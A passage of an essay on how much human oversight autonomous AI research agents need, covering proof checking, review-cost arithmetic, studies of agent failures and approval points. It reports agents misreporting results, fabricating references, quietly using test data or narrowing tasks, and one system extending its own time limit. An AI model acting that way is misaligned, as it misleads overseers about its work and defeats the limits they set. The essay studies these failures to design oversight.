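Anthropic acknowledged this gap, writing in its notes that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says" (quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI*, 2026). AI models had compared the file with the paper, and Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that people could check it. OpenAI's Lean file proved a slightly weaker time bound than its paper, but that bound still refutes the hypothesis. Both companies' files measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers referred to an ordinary computer. By 6 November, an independent researcher using Claude-based tools had reported checks that close this second gap for both companies. Another volunteer read both formal statements by hand but didn't compare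 them with the papers. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali also posted simpler proofs, which people can follow without using Lean.

These mismatches were harmless, but others might not be. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop*, worries more about people or models mistranslating a theorem into Lean than about bugs in Lean itself, and points to a paper arguing that one formalization does not match the written proof.

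People have less left to check if they write the theorem statement before the agent starts. A Lean tool called comparator takes a trusted file containing the theorem without a proof, and checks that the submitted theorem and all its definitions match exactly. It also checks the proof with several independently written kernels. The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator whenever a proof might be malicious, and includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. Anthropic used comparator when its agents spent a little under two weeks translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The tool confirmed that their statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Someone still has to trust the statement in Mathlib, but many people use the library and can notice a mistake.

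Minimal oversight is therefore reasonable for the proof search if someone competent reads the statement being proved. Reading the statement takes far less time than following the search, and nothing in the 14 million tokens could substitute for that check.

### Why biology is harder

No test in biology works like a proof checker. Zitnik describes the feedback in biology as sparse, delayed and noisy. Tests were slow and noisy even in the protein-synthesis project at Ginkgo Bioworks, which had an easy target, a protein that glowed. A drug developer wants to know whether a compound will help patients, but a test on cells in a dish measures only something related.

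Suppose an agent proposes 500 compounds, of which five work. A quick test passes 80% of the compounds that work and 5% of those that don't. Four working compounds pass, along with about 25 others, so only about 14% of the compounds that pass actually work. If the laboratory can thoroughly test only five of these and picks them at random, it will on average find fewer than one that works.

Doubling the number of proposals doubles both groups and leaves the share at 14%. Reducing the false-pass rate from 5% to 1% raises the share to about 45%. LatchBio, a company that sells software for biological data, likewise argues that productivity in drug discovery depends much more on how well a test predicts benefit to patients than on how many candidates it can handle.

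An agent that learns from the quick test can make the problem worse. It keeps whatever passes, so over time it collects compounds that exploit the test's flaws along with ones that pass legitimately. *Keeping AI Scientist Agents Pointed at Reality* stresses that this requires no deception, because searching and keeping what passes is enough. Using real measurements doesn't prevent it if they measure the wrong thing. People are therefore most useful in deciding whether the quick test still tracks the real goal and which compounds should go on to the expensive test. Zitnik proposes a similar division of labour, in which scientists choose the experiments and AI keeps a record linking each result to its hypothesis.

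### Safeguards before autonomy

Tang and colleagues object to minimal oversight mainly because of the damage an agent could do. They argue that developers must put risk control ahead of autonomy, since a mistake in handling a pathogen could cause an outbreak and wrong reaction conditions could cause an explosion. They want safety reviews to cover an agent's actions as well as its output, because whether an action is dangerous depends on the setting. For example, an agent might follow a chemical procedure correctly and still release a toxic gas.

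Their framework has three parts. Under "human regulation", developers would need certification, users would need a licence, as drivers do, and specially trained committees would review autonomous research. "Agent alignment" means training the agent to recognise risks and follow expert practice. They note that this is difficult because researchers publish their findings but rarely record the sequence of decisions behind them. "Agent regulation and environmental feedback" covers both what the agent is allowed to do and what it learns from its surroundings. For instance, an agent could have read-only access to files, rehearse an experiment in simulation, or ask a committee of experts before using a dangerous tool.

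The paper subtitled "prioritizing safeguarding over autonomy" recommends, as an interim policy, close expert supervision where automatic safety measures are immature, and autonomy only in well-understood, lower-risk situations. An agent would start with restricted tasks and gain freedom as it met safety targets. This policy leaves more room for minimal oversight than the subtitle suggests. For example, a computation on public data, with no access to anything else, could run with little supervision from the start.

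The paper has little evidence on how well these measures work. Tang and colleagues did not test attacks on existing systems, and they say their analysis does not apply to well-designed systems with comprehensive safeguards. They give good reasons for caution around dangerous materials, but no way to tell when a particular check is worth the delay it causes.

### Whether science needs autonomous agents

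Mohammad Hosseini, an assistant professor of preventive medicine at Northwestern University, doubts in Newsday (June 2026) that science needs autonomous tools at all. He argues that claims that they save money often leave out the cost of developing them, their environmental effects, the people who must check their results and the work that others must repeat because of errors. On climate change, he thinks the world already has enough data and plans and mainly lacks action. He also expects opaque tools to lead scientists to report outcomes without the uncertainties behind them, which would damage public trust.

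He wants "AI in the loop", with AI checking and strengthening work that people do, rather than the usual arrangement, in which humans in the loop verify what an autonomous system produces. He fears that people will otherwise become an add-on to science and lose control over what counts as science.

The point about cost is a good one, and any comparison of an agent with a researcher should include the checking. TasteVal's $282 covers the agents and the computing, but not the people who built eight easily scored problems. Hosseini's general conclusion is harder to defend. He wants tools that help people do important work they cannot do alone, and the 3-SAT algorithm fits that description because a model answered, without help, a question experts had studied for 27 years.

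In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) make the positive case with examples from Krenn's physics research. His group's programs have designed quantum experiments that no physicist had found, and laboratories have carried out many of them. He and two other physicists also used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors, which register tiny distortions of space. The programs found more than a dozen designs that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than those hundreds of researchers had developed over decades. After half a year of analysis, the team could calculate that the designs worked but could not explain why.

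An agent may produce designs that no one understands but that separate software can verify. If the agent had to justify every choice to a person before continuing, such designs might never get past the first approval point. This is an argument for autonomy that doesn't rely on speed. A sensible overseer would therefore insist on an independent check of the result and would not reject an idea merely for being strange.

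Krenn and Champion consider understanding a central aim of science, so for them verifying a discovery is not enough. They propose AI teachers that could explain such discoveries to people. In the future they describe, people still set the broad directions and allocate resources. They also warn that hidden biases in the design of artificial scientists could systematically leave whole areas unexplored. Checking individual results would not reveal this, because every result could be correct, so someone also has to look at what the agents never tried.

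### When reviewing a step pays

Much of this disagreement is about different kinds of work, and simple arithmetic helps to separate them. Reviewing a step is worthwhile when

**p × d × L > c**

where p is the chance that the step contains an error, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss avoided by catching it at that moment, and c is the cost of the review, including the delay. The left side is the average saving from a review. All four numbers are estimates, but even rough ones can settle many cases.

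When a computation is cheap and anyone can repeat it, the team should let the agent run it and look at the results later. A TasteVal run with Opus 5.5 costs $282 and may use 40 hours of computing, so a two-hour experiment within it costs about $14. Jaffe and Sherburn assume an expert costs $119 an hour, which makes a 15-minute review about $30. Reviewing each experiment beforehand would therefore cost more than it saved, even if every experiment were faulty and the reviewer caught every fault.

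Suppose a month-long laboratory experiment costs $20,000 and there is a 15% chance that a flaw in the plan makes it useless. A reviewer who spends four hours on the plan catches such a flaw 60% of the time. If the laboratory sits idle for one day during the review, the delay costs a thirtieth of $20,000, or about $670, and the reviewer's time brings the total to about $1,140. The review saves $1,800 on average, which is more than it costs. The table shows how easily that can change.

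| Step under review | p | d | L | Average saving | c | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour computation | 100% | 100% | $14 | $14 | $30 | No |
| Month-long experiment, answer in a day | 15% | 60% | $20,000 | $1,800 | $1,140 | Yes |
| The same, with a less capable reviewer | 15% | 30% | $20,000 | $900 | $1,140 | No |
| The same, with the capable reviewer but a week's wait | 15% | 60% | $20,000 | $1,800 | $5,140 | No |

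The last two rows are reasons to find a better reviewer, or to book one in advance so that the laboratory doesn't stand idle, rather than to start the experiment unchecked. A team that assumes a high value for d may be running reviews that catch very little.

L depends on timing. Catching the flaw before the experiment starts saves the whole $20,000, but catching it halfway through saves only about half. If an automatic test will find an error an hour later anyway, a human review now saves one hour's work. L can also be much larger than the cost of the step. If the agent reuses one data-processing script in 1,000 of the $14 experiments, a mistake in that script could waste $14,000. A $30 review then pays as long as p × d exceeds about 0.2%. An error in a cheap result can also waste far more than the result cost to produce once other researchers build on it, so a person should normally check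 the result before publication even if nobody checked the steps.

A verifier lowers p, the chance of an error, but how much depends on the verifier. Once Lean has accepted a proof, the chance of a false step is close to zero and nearly all the remaining risk is in the statement, so the reviewer should spend their time checking that. A quick biological test lowers p much less, and the errors it misses may also look convincing to a person, which lowers d, the chance that the reviewer catches them. The cost of review, c, should also include the chance that the reviewer stops a good experiment, as someone might have done with the detector designs that nobody could explain.

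### Harm that cannot be undone

The inequality compares averages, which are a good guide when a team can absorb a loss and carry on. For example, a bad run that wastes computing costs a few dollars, which the savings from hundreds of good runs easily cover. Averages are a poor guide when a failure could cause a death, release a pathogen or leak a medical record, because those savings can't make up for the harm.

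Suppose that skipping a review saves $2,000 per run, and that each unreviewed run has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident valued at $1 million. The average loss from accidents is $1,000 per run, so skipping the review saves a net $1,000 per run on average. Over 500 runs, however, the chance of at least one accident is 39%. If the accident kills someone, the savings do not compensate that person, who may not have known about the experiment. An accident could also close the laboratory, which would then lose the savings it expected from the remaining runs.

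The estimates of p and L are also least reliable when the possible loss is enormous. There is no agreed price for an epidemic, and a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. An agent with a 1% chance of causing a disaster on each run would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without one. A small error in p can reverse the decision when L is enormous, though it hardly matters when L is $14.

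Computer-only projects can also belong in this category. Krenn and Champion mention the accidental discovery of an easily reproducible bioweapon, or of an algorithm that breaks modern encryption. Restoring a saved state would recover the files, but people would still remember what they had read.

For steps like these, a team should decide which outcomes it will not risk for any saving, then remove the agent's access to tools that could cause them. If the project needs such a tool, the agent should have to stop and get a qualified person's approval before each use, regardless of the average. The team can then use the inequality to decide how much review the rest of the work gets.

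## How unsupervised runs go wrong, and where the errors show

How much review can help depends on how often unreviewed work goes wrong, and recent evidence from research done entirely on computers is discouraging. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all connected with US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-up studies to their own papers. Nine agents each attempted all 15 studies, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a full list of the conditions the follow-up had to meet, and had internet access and no time limit. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, which covers whether the paper describes the work truthfully.

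GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed. A paper fails if it misses a single criterion, but those six agents still scored zero when Lee and colleagues lowered the requirement to 90% of the criteria. An AI judge did the grading, and the choice of judge affects how many papers pass. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the submissions with a different model and set-up, and twice as many passed. Both sets of grades showed the same vendors' agents to be more reliable.

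Most of these failures produce a paper that looks normal. An overseer who wants to find them has to know where to look.

| Failure | How it arises | What the report looks like | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented numbers | The agent takes a value from another run, or reports work it never did | An ordinary table of results | Result files and logs, or nowhere if the agent saved no output |
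| False references | The agent makes up a source, or cites a real one that does not support the claim | An ordinary bibliography | The report, read beside the cited works |
| Use of test data | The agent finds the answers, or tunes its method on data reserved for the final test | A good score | Code and download logs |
| Selective reporting | The agent tries many versions and writes up the best | One tidy experiment | Logs of every run, or nowhere if the agent deleted the rest |
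| A measure that does not answer the question | The agent picks a convenient dataset, score or cutoff | A clear answer to a slightly different question | Sometimes the report, otherwise the code |
| An unsupported conclusion | The agent keeps its first explanation despite the data | A confident explanation | Often the report's own tables |
| An early error that later steps build on | The agent treats a wrong intermediate answer as settled | A consistent argument from a false start | The log of the early step |

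### Numbers and references

In 2025, Beel and colleagues independently evaluated The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's 2024 system. They found that it had written papers with invented numerical results and experiments that did not support the stated conclusions, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues recount.

Newer agents still report wrong numbers, but most of these do not seem to be invented. The judge in *Into the Unknown* found that 85 submissions contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 contained false claims of completed work. The agent had typed a result into its code and presented it as computed in only two submissions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then checked 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run. The files contained no source for the rest, but this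 does not prove invention, because an agent may compute a value and fail to save it. Nobody sorted the errors of the 2024 system in this way, so we cannot say how much the share of invented results has changed.

An error rate measured on one agent is a poor guide to another's. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three coding agents write 117 computer-science papers, then compared the papers with the agents' files. The reported results did not match the files in 5% of the papers by Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code. In the newer *Into the Unknown* test, the judge found no such mismatch in any of GPT-6-Astra's 15 papers.

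Misplaced numbers are hard to catch with simple software. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, a program that only checks whether a reported value appears somewhere in the agent's files accepts 87–95% of misplaced numbers. In one paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in its files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a better checker, which compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the result files. It also tests whether slightly different numbers would match just as well by chance. Human annotators agreed with it on 78 of 85 certified numbers. It certified only about a quarter of all numbers, but most of the rest were also correct. A failed check is therefore a reason for a person to look, not evidence of misconduct.

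Some references in agents' papers do not exist. Zhang and colleagues found fabricated references in 8% of Codex's papers, 36% of Claude Code's and 72% of Kimi Code's. Software can find these by looking up each title in a catalogue. Other references exist but don't support the sentence they follow, including several that the researchers removed from the Error Diffusion paper. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined three systems in which several agents write a research report together. It measured citation recall, which usually means the share of statements that the cited sources fully support. Recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

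The same study traced each error to the agent that caused it. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report came from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, even though its own work had one of the lowest error rates. An agent's influence on the final text can matter more than its error rate, so an overseer with little time should start with the most influential agent.

### Use of test data

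Machine learning researchers set aside part of their data, the test set, to measure how well a finished method works on cases it has not seen. If the method has already benefited from the test set's answers, its score is little evidence of how well it will handle new cases.

*DiscoveryAgent* compared several research agents on ProteinGym, a benchmark built on 217 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations change proteins. It excluded Kosmos, an AI system that carries out long research projects on its own, because Kosmos had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet during its run. The paper's own agent also downloaded test data in an earlier round. This can happen without a clever agent or a bad motive, because the answers to a public benchmark are online and an agent searching for useful data may find them. The final report can then show an excellent model and give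 no reason to doubt it, because the download appears only in the log.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested for this under controlled conditions. They invented a task, working out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes, so that it could not have been in any model's training data. They then secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70% respectively, and a score well above that would suggest that the system had access to the test labels.

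Luo and colleagues tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Neither looked at the test answers during training, but in five of its 20 runs The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the supplied data or made up a new dataset. Three of those five runs reported 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, once to save time, and neither paper mentioned the change. Luo and colleagues could tell that the perfect scores were impossible because they had set the highest score that could be reached honestly. In ordinary research nobody knows that limit, so 100% on an easier dataset might be mistaken for a breakthrough.

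Newer agents still misuse reserved data. Lee and colleagues' judge flagged it in 23 of 135 submissions, including one by GPT-6-Astra.

### Selective reporting

Reporting only the best of many results overstates performance, even when every number is real. Suppose an agent tries 20 versions of a method, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on a test of 1,000 questions. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 will score about 82.4% on average. A paper that reports only this version shows an improvement of more than two points that does not exist. Related versions tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller, but an agent can try hundreds of versions overnight, which makes it larger.

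Luo and colleagues tested how The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory choose which results to report. They took five experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test results. Validation data are a separate set used to choose between versions. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A system that properly ignored the test scores would have kept its original choice. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, up from 0%. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

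This bias came from the design of both systems, which let the part that selects experiments see the test scores. Developers can prevent the bias without having a person watch the run, by withholding the scores from the agent until it has committed to a final version.

Agents also select results when nobody has built in a selection step. In InnovationEval, a 2026 case study described by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. After the evaluator removed the selection that the rules did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained. Because an agent's report may omit such selection, a reviewer needs a record of the number of runs and the score of each.

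### Measures that do not answer the question

An agent can measure the wrong thing even when it does everything else correctly. Luo and colleagues gave their two systems a pair of equally valid accuracy measures, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. They arranged the errors in the test data so that one measure would give a higher score. If the agents had been trying to flatter their results, they would have reported the higher score.

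They did not, but their choices of measure still made little sense. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both, but in many runs it substituted its own measures.

The choice of dataset was just as arbitrary. In 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, Agent Laboratory picked the first four of 20 datasets, regardless of how the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across five difficulty levels until the researchers told it the best previous score on each dataset. It then made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest level, up from 18.0%. A reader would see four named datasets and a good result, and would probably assume that the agent had a reason for choosing them.

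In specialist work, only a specialist may recognise the mistake. *TxBench-PP* (2026), which tests agents on early-stage drug research, reviewed 1,834 failed runs. Among failures with an identifiable scientific error, 71% involved an unsuitable method or a badly chosen cutoff. In one task, the data showed that a compound bound strongly to eight proteins, with a clear gap between those and the weaker binders, but the agents listed all 33 proteins with any measurable binding. In another, the experiment produced two kinds of measurement, and the agent analysed the wrong one. These agents had mostly inspected the data and run plausible analyses, so a reviewer who checked only that the code worked would have approved their results.

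A pharmacologist might notice from the report that 33 is too many. It would be harder to tell from the report that the wrong measurement was chosen, because the numbers are real and the calculation is correct.

### Conclusions that the experiments do not support

Some errors are visible in the agent's own report, where the data contradict its explanation. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) gives an example from particle physics. The researchers told an agent something false about how electrons appear in a detector, and the agent rejected it after looking at the data. It then proposed telling particles apart by the spread of their detection times, and defended the method with three claims that its own tables refute. An overseer who had seen the agent reject the planted falsehood might have trusted the rest of its work too much.

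*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found similar behaviour in the step-by-step records of agents, known as traces. One agent had to identify a molecule from measurements of its hydrogen atoms. Its proposed structure predicted a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the experiment showed three. The agent noted the discrepancy but kept the structure as its final answer. Another agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the correct one, never consulted the list, and guessed. A report could show the first error, but only the trace would show that the second agent never consulted its list.

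These agents may be answering partly from memory. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested this by removing the evidence behind the right answer from biological datasets. Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. They often reported that the data did not support an answer but still gave the original one. They often kept that answer even when the researchers reversed the evidence to favour another. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict established biology, but most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict.

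Minimal oversight can miss this because the conclusion may be true. The person who reads the final result may recognise it as right and approve the paper, although the experiment contributed nothing. On a question with an unknown answer, the same habit would produce a confident guess presented with irrelevant data. One useful test is to give the agent a copy of the data with the key evidence removed and see whether its conclusion changes.

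Agents also check their own work too leniently. Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 submissions and found this in 58. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6-Sol, for instance, made substantial attempts to improve its method, then acknowledged that the method did worse than the standard one on all three materials used to test whether it would transfer. It wrote the paper around these results instead of working further on the method. That is honest, and a negative result can be worth publishing, but the scientist who set the task had asked for a method that worked.

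### Small errors that later steps build on

*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 30 September 2026) describes a chemistry agent asked whether a certain molecule had known side effects on the liver and bile system. The case closely resembles an example in *ChemToolAgent* (2024), a study of a language model equipped with chemistry software, and may well come from it. In that example, the agent sent the molecule's structure, written as a line of text, to a program that predicts side effects. The program rejected the text as invalid. The agent set out to convert it to a standard form and try again, and eventually answered yes, when the correct answer was no.

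By itself, this is one wrong answer to a test question, but Mukherjee worries about what happens when the next decision depends on it. In a drug project, a false warning about the liver could lead an agent to drop a good compound, and a false all-clear could send a harmful one on to further tests. The final report might then discuss the remaining candidates accurately and at length without mentioning that a program had returned an error message.

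*Mozi* (2026), which describes an agent system for drug discovery, explains that such errors do so much damage because each stage takes its input from the one before. If the agent starts with a version of a protein that has nothing to do with the disease, every later calculation is worthless, however carefully the agent does it. Even if an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, the whole chain is right only 67% of the time if no later step corrects an earlier one.

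In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch program included them at only one setting. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had run, and took the list of expected experiments from the launch program instead of the plan. The check reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned ones had never started, and the agent trusted this figure in its later reviews. The log of completed runs contained no error, so someone would have had to compare the original plan with the code to find the gap.

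An early wrong belief can also shape how an agent interprets later problems. In a trace from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, an agent running a simulation of atoms mistook a folder for a file. It blamed the resulting failure on the heating rate and went through three errors without revising any of its six hypotheses.

There is some evidence that the start of a run deserves the most attention. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of agent traces, 116 contained at least one error. In 68.1% of those, the first error came with the first use of a tool. This figure probably exaggerates the pattern, because the software usually made the agent's first real action a tool call. Still, checking the first few steps takes little effort and can catch errors before they spread.

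### What the paper alone reveals

Luo and colleagues measured how much a reviewer loses by seeing only the paper. They assembled 200 projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without, and inserted some faults by hand because the agents had not produced enough. An AI model then judged whether each project was faulty, first from the paper alone and then from the paper with the logs and code.

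| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Use of test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the paper alone was almost useless to this reviewer. The logs and code helped most in detecting the use of test data, which the code often shows directly.

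An accuracy of 74% is still too low for an unattended check. With full access, the reviewer flagged 78.3% of the faulty projects but also 30.0% of the sound ones. If one paper in ten had the fault, the reviewer would correctly flag about 78 of every 1,000 papers and wrongly flag 270, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right. The model dates from 2025, and a current one would probably do better, but a person would still have to follow up the warnings.

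Reviewers who see only the paper also tend to be generous. Zhang and colleagues gave their 117 papers to an automatic reviewer that reads only the manuscript. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it gave human submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. AI reviewers that could also see the code and results scored the same papers 0.85 points lower, though they may have been stricter overall, so access to the files might not explain the whole drop. Zhang and colleagues also read the papers and files, and judged that none of the 117 was good enough for a top conference.

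Often, nobody outside the project has the necessary records. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of the 24 systems they examined had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution traces, which are needed to reproduce a run. Agents also keep poor records. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of 135 submissions lacked adequate versions of required files, such as a plan written before the experiments or a log for each training run.

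Reviewers can miss an error even when the records contain the evidence. *DiscoveryAgent* altered the final claims of several agents to test whether AI auditors would notice. In one case, it removed a warning from a coding agent's report that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the change. The evidence was still in the trace, but it was scattered across separate experiments.

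### Runs that stall or repeat themselves

Other failures are obvious to anyone who looks at the screen. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026) used research agents at Nokia Bell Labs to improve a search program for telecom engineers. Given a report of a network fault, the program must find the document that explains how to fix it. The agents could change how the program represented documents, which examples it learned from and how it was trained.

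The agents needed what Min and colleagues call "babysitting". They went idle or stopped early despite an instruction to "never stop", and left much of the available computing power unused. Cursor Composer 2.5 often repeated experiments it had already done. GPT-OSS 120B, which was supposed to direct other agents, often explained how to start the run instead of starting it. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to repair the surrounding software rather than do research. Min and colleagues eventually solved the early stopping with a short ordinary program that restarted the agent whenever it quit.

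The results were still respectable. The agents' best program put a correct document first for 34% of queries, compared with 38% for the company's best system, which people had designed. The project took 10 weeks, while the earlier human work took about 10 months. Min and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because the agents started from code, data and tests that people had prepared. The results also come from a single task and a small number of runs.

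Stalling and repetition waste money but seldom lead to false statements in the paper. They may also make a run seem more closely supervised than it is, since a person can restart a stalled agent every day without checking any of its claims.

The agents also kept to a narrow range of ideas, a weakness that was harder to see. Some had documentation describing techniques that the company's best system used, such as combining several models, but none tried any of them. The log of such a run contains a series of sensible experiments, so only someone who knows what else was possible would notice the gap. Min and colleagues recommend that people direct the search, which in this case would have meant asking for the missing techniques.

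### Agents that overstep their instructions

Exceeding instructions is a different problem from getting the science wrong, because the agent's results may still be correct. When The AI Scientist extended its own time limit in 2024, the extra time didn't make its findings false, but its developers could no longer rely on any restriction the agent could edit.

In current research agents, the best-documented form is reducing the task without permission, which happened in 21 of the 64 traces that Lee and colleagues read. The agent ran fewer experiments than required, made an easier comparison or pursued a narrower goal. Lee and colleagues accept that such changes can be reasonable in research, and a supervisor might have agreed to many of them, but nobody had the chance to refuse. Readers can judge the smaller study on its merits if the paper states the change, but if the paper leaves it out,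 as the Agent Laboratory papers did with the change of dataset, they believe that the agent did the original study.

These cases differ from loopholes. In Lange and colleagues' tests, the agent that raised its mathematics score by submitting a majority answer broke no stated rule, so a better rule might have prevented the problem. *DiscoveryAgent*, however, downloaded test data despite instructions not to, so clearer wording might not have helped.

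Either problem is hard to spot in the final report, because it describes the study the agent chose to present. A reviewer has to compare the original instructions with the log and the code, and check whether the agent met, changed or dropped each requirement. This is much easier if the reviewer reads the instructions before the report, because a well-written report tends to make the agent's version of the task seem like the natural one.

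Written instructions are a weak control. Min and colleagues' agents stopped even when told not to, and a separate program had to keep them going. If a team cannot accept a certain action, it should likewise make that action impossible rather than just forbid it, for example by blocking the website that hosts the test answers or by storing the time limit where the agent cannot edit it.

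## Where to place human approval

A team can block an action only if it can name the action in advance. It can't write a rule against every weak question or unfair comparison, so someone has to read the particular plan and judge it. An approval point's usefulness depends on where in the project it comes.

### What a person can still change

| Approval point | What a person can still change | What they cannot see yet |
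|---|---|---|
| Question | The topic, the goal and the measure of success | Whether the data can answer the question |
| Design | Methods, comparisons, datasets and cutoffs | Whether the code will follow the plan |
| Before spending | The code, the budget, and whether to run it at all | The results |
| After results | The interpretation and the next experiment | How the paper will present the results |
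| Before publication | The wording, and whether to publish | Errors that neither the paper nor the records reveal |

A later review can prevent less of the loss, but the reviewer has more evidence. Someone approving a research question may have only one paragraph to read, whereas someone approving a paper can also read the code, logs and results. In the inequality p × d × L > c, L, the loss a review can prevent, is therefore highest at the start, while d, the chance of catching an error, is often highest near the end.

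Approval just before a large expense is a reasonable compromise. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes an agent that tries to improve ad-ranking models. An engineer can approve, change or end the work between any two stages. If the agent has made a baseless code change, the engineer can read the code and catch it before training starts and adds computing costs.

Some pauses for approval work better when tied to an event than to a stage of the project. *NORA* (2026), which describes an agent for research with geographic data, lists nine pauses. Several come at familiar stages, such as the choice of an idea and the final submission. Others occur only in certain events, for instance when the agent is about to download a very large file or use synthetic data in place of real data. The pause for synthetic data is well chosen, because Luo and colleagues found agents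 replacing the data they had been given without mentioning it in the paper. A reviewer at a fixed stage could easily miss such a switch if the agent made it afterwards.

### Three approval points in social science

Most developers choose approval points by judgement, and few have tested the choice. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested HLER, a system in which a language model proposes and writes up social-science studies based on existing survey data. A person chooses the research question, reviews the identification strategy (the reasoning for treating a pattern in the data as cause and effect), and decides whether to publish.

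In HLER, the person approves the question and the strategy before seeing the final estimates, so they can't favour a method because they like its answer. Many researchers register their plans in advance for the same reason. HLER makes this order the default, and skipping it takes deliberate effort.

HLER also uses fixed programs, instead of the language model, to prepare the data and calculate the estimates. In the comparison system, the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) wrote its own code for these tasks, and nobody approved anything. Both systems used identical prompts for the reasoning tasks they shared.

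Zhu and colleagues ran HLER and a system without its safeguards 25 times each on each of four datasets, for 200 main runs. They made 80 further runs to test the safeguards separately. Three experts judged whether the data could support the question, whether the causal reasoning was credible, and whether the paper matched its own results. In the main runs, 72% of those without the safeguards had at least one critical failure, versus 16% of those with HLER.

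| Dataset | PubMed results for its name | Failures without safeguards | Failures under HLER | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 64% | 12% | 52 points |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 72% | 16% | 56 points |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 64% | 20% | 44 points |
| Liaoning population registers, about 1749–1909 | 2 | 88% | 16% | 72 points |

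Zhu and colleagues expected the safeguards to help most on data the model knew least about. They roughly measured familiarity by counting results in PubMed, a database of medical literature. The Liaoning registers had only two results, and the safeguards helped most there, as predicted. But the safeguards helped least on the retirement study, which had far fewer results than UK Biobank. The pattern therefore depends on the Liaoning registers, where 22 of 25 runs without safeguards failed, compared with 16 to 18 on the other datasets. Supervising unfamiliar material more closely is sensible, but this experiment is only weak evidence for it.

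### How much the people contributed

The fall from 72% to 16% is the combined effect of human approval and fixed code. The 80 further runs, on the nutrition survey and the retirement study, tested the two separately and together.

| | No human approval | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the data code | 14 of 20 failed (70%) | 9 of 20 failed (45%) |
| Fixed data code | 7 of 20 failed (35%) | 4 of 20 failed (20%) |

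Fixed code alone halved the failures, from 14 to 7, while human approval alone reduced them to 9. Fixed code therefore helped at least as much as human approval, though a difference of two runs means little with 20 runs per condition. A team that can adopt only one of these safeguards should probably start with the code, because it needs nobody's attention once it is written.

Removing both safeguards raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, while removing only approval raised it by 15 and removing only fixed code raised it by 25. Zhu and colleagues see this as a tentative sign that the safeguards strengthen each other, but we would expect the same result if they prevented some of the same failures. Compared with having neither safeguard, fixed code alone lowered the failure rate by 35 points and approval alone by 25, but together they lowered it by 50, less than the sum of 60. The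 sample is too small to settle the question, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

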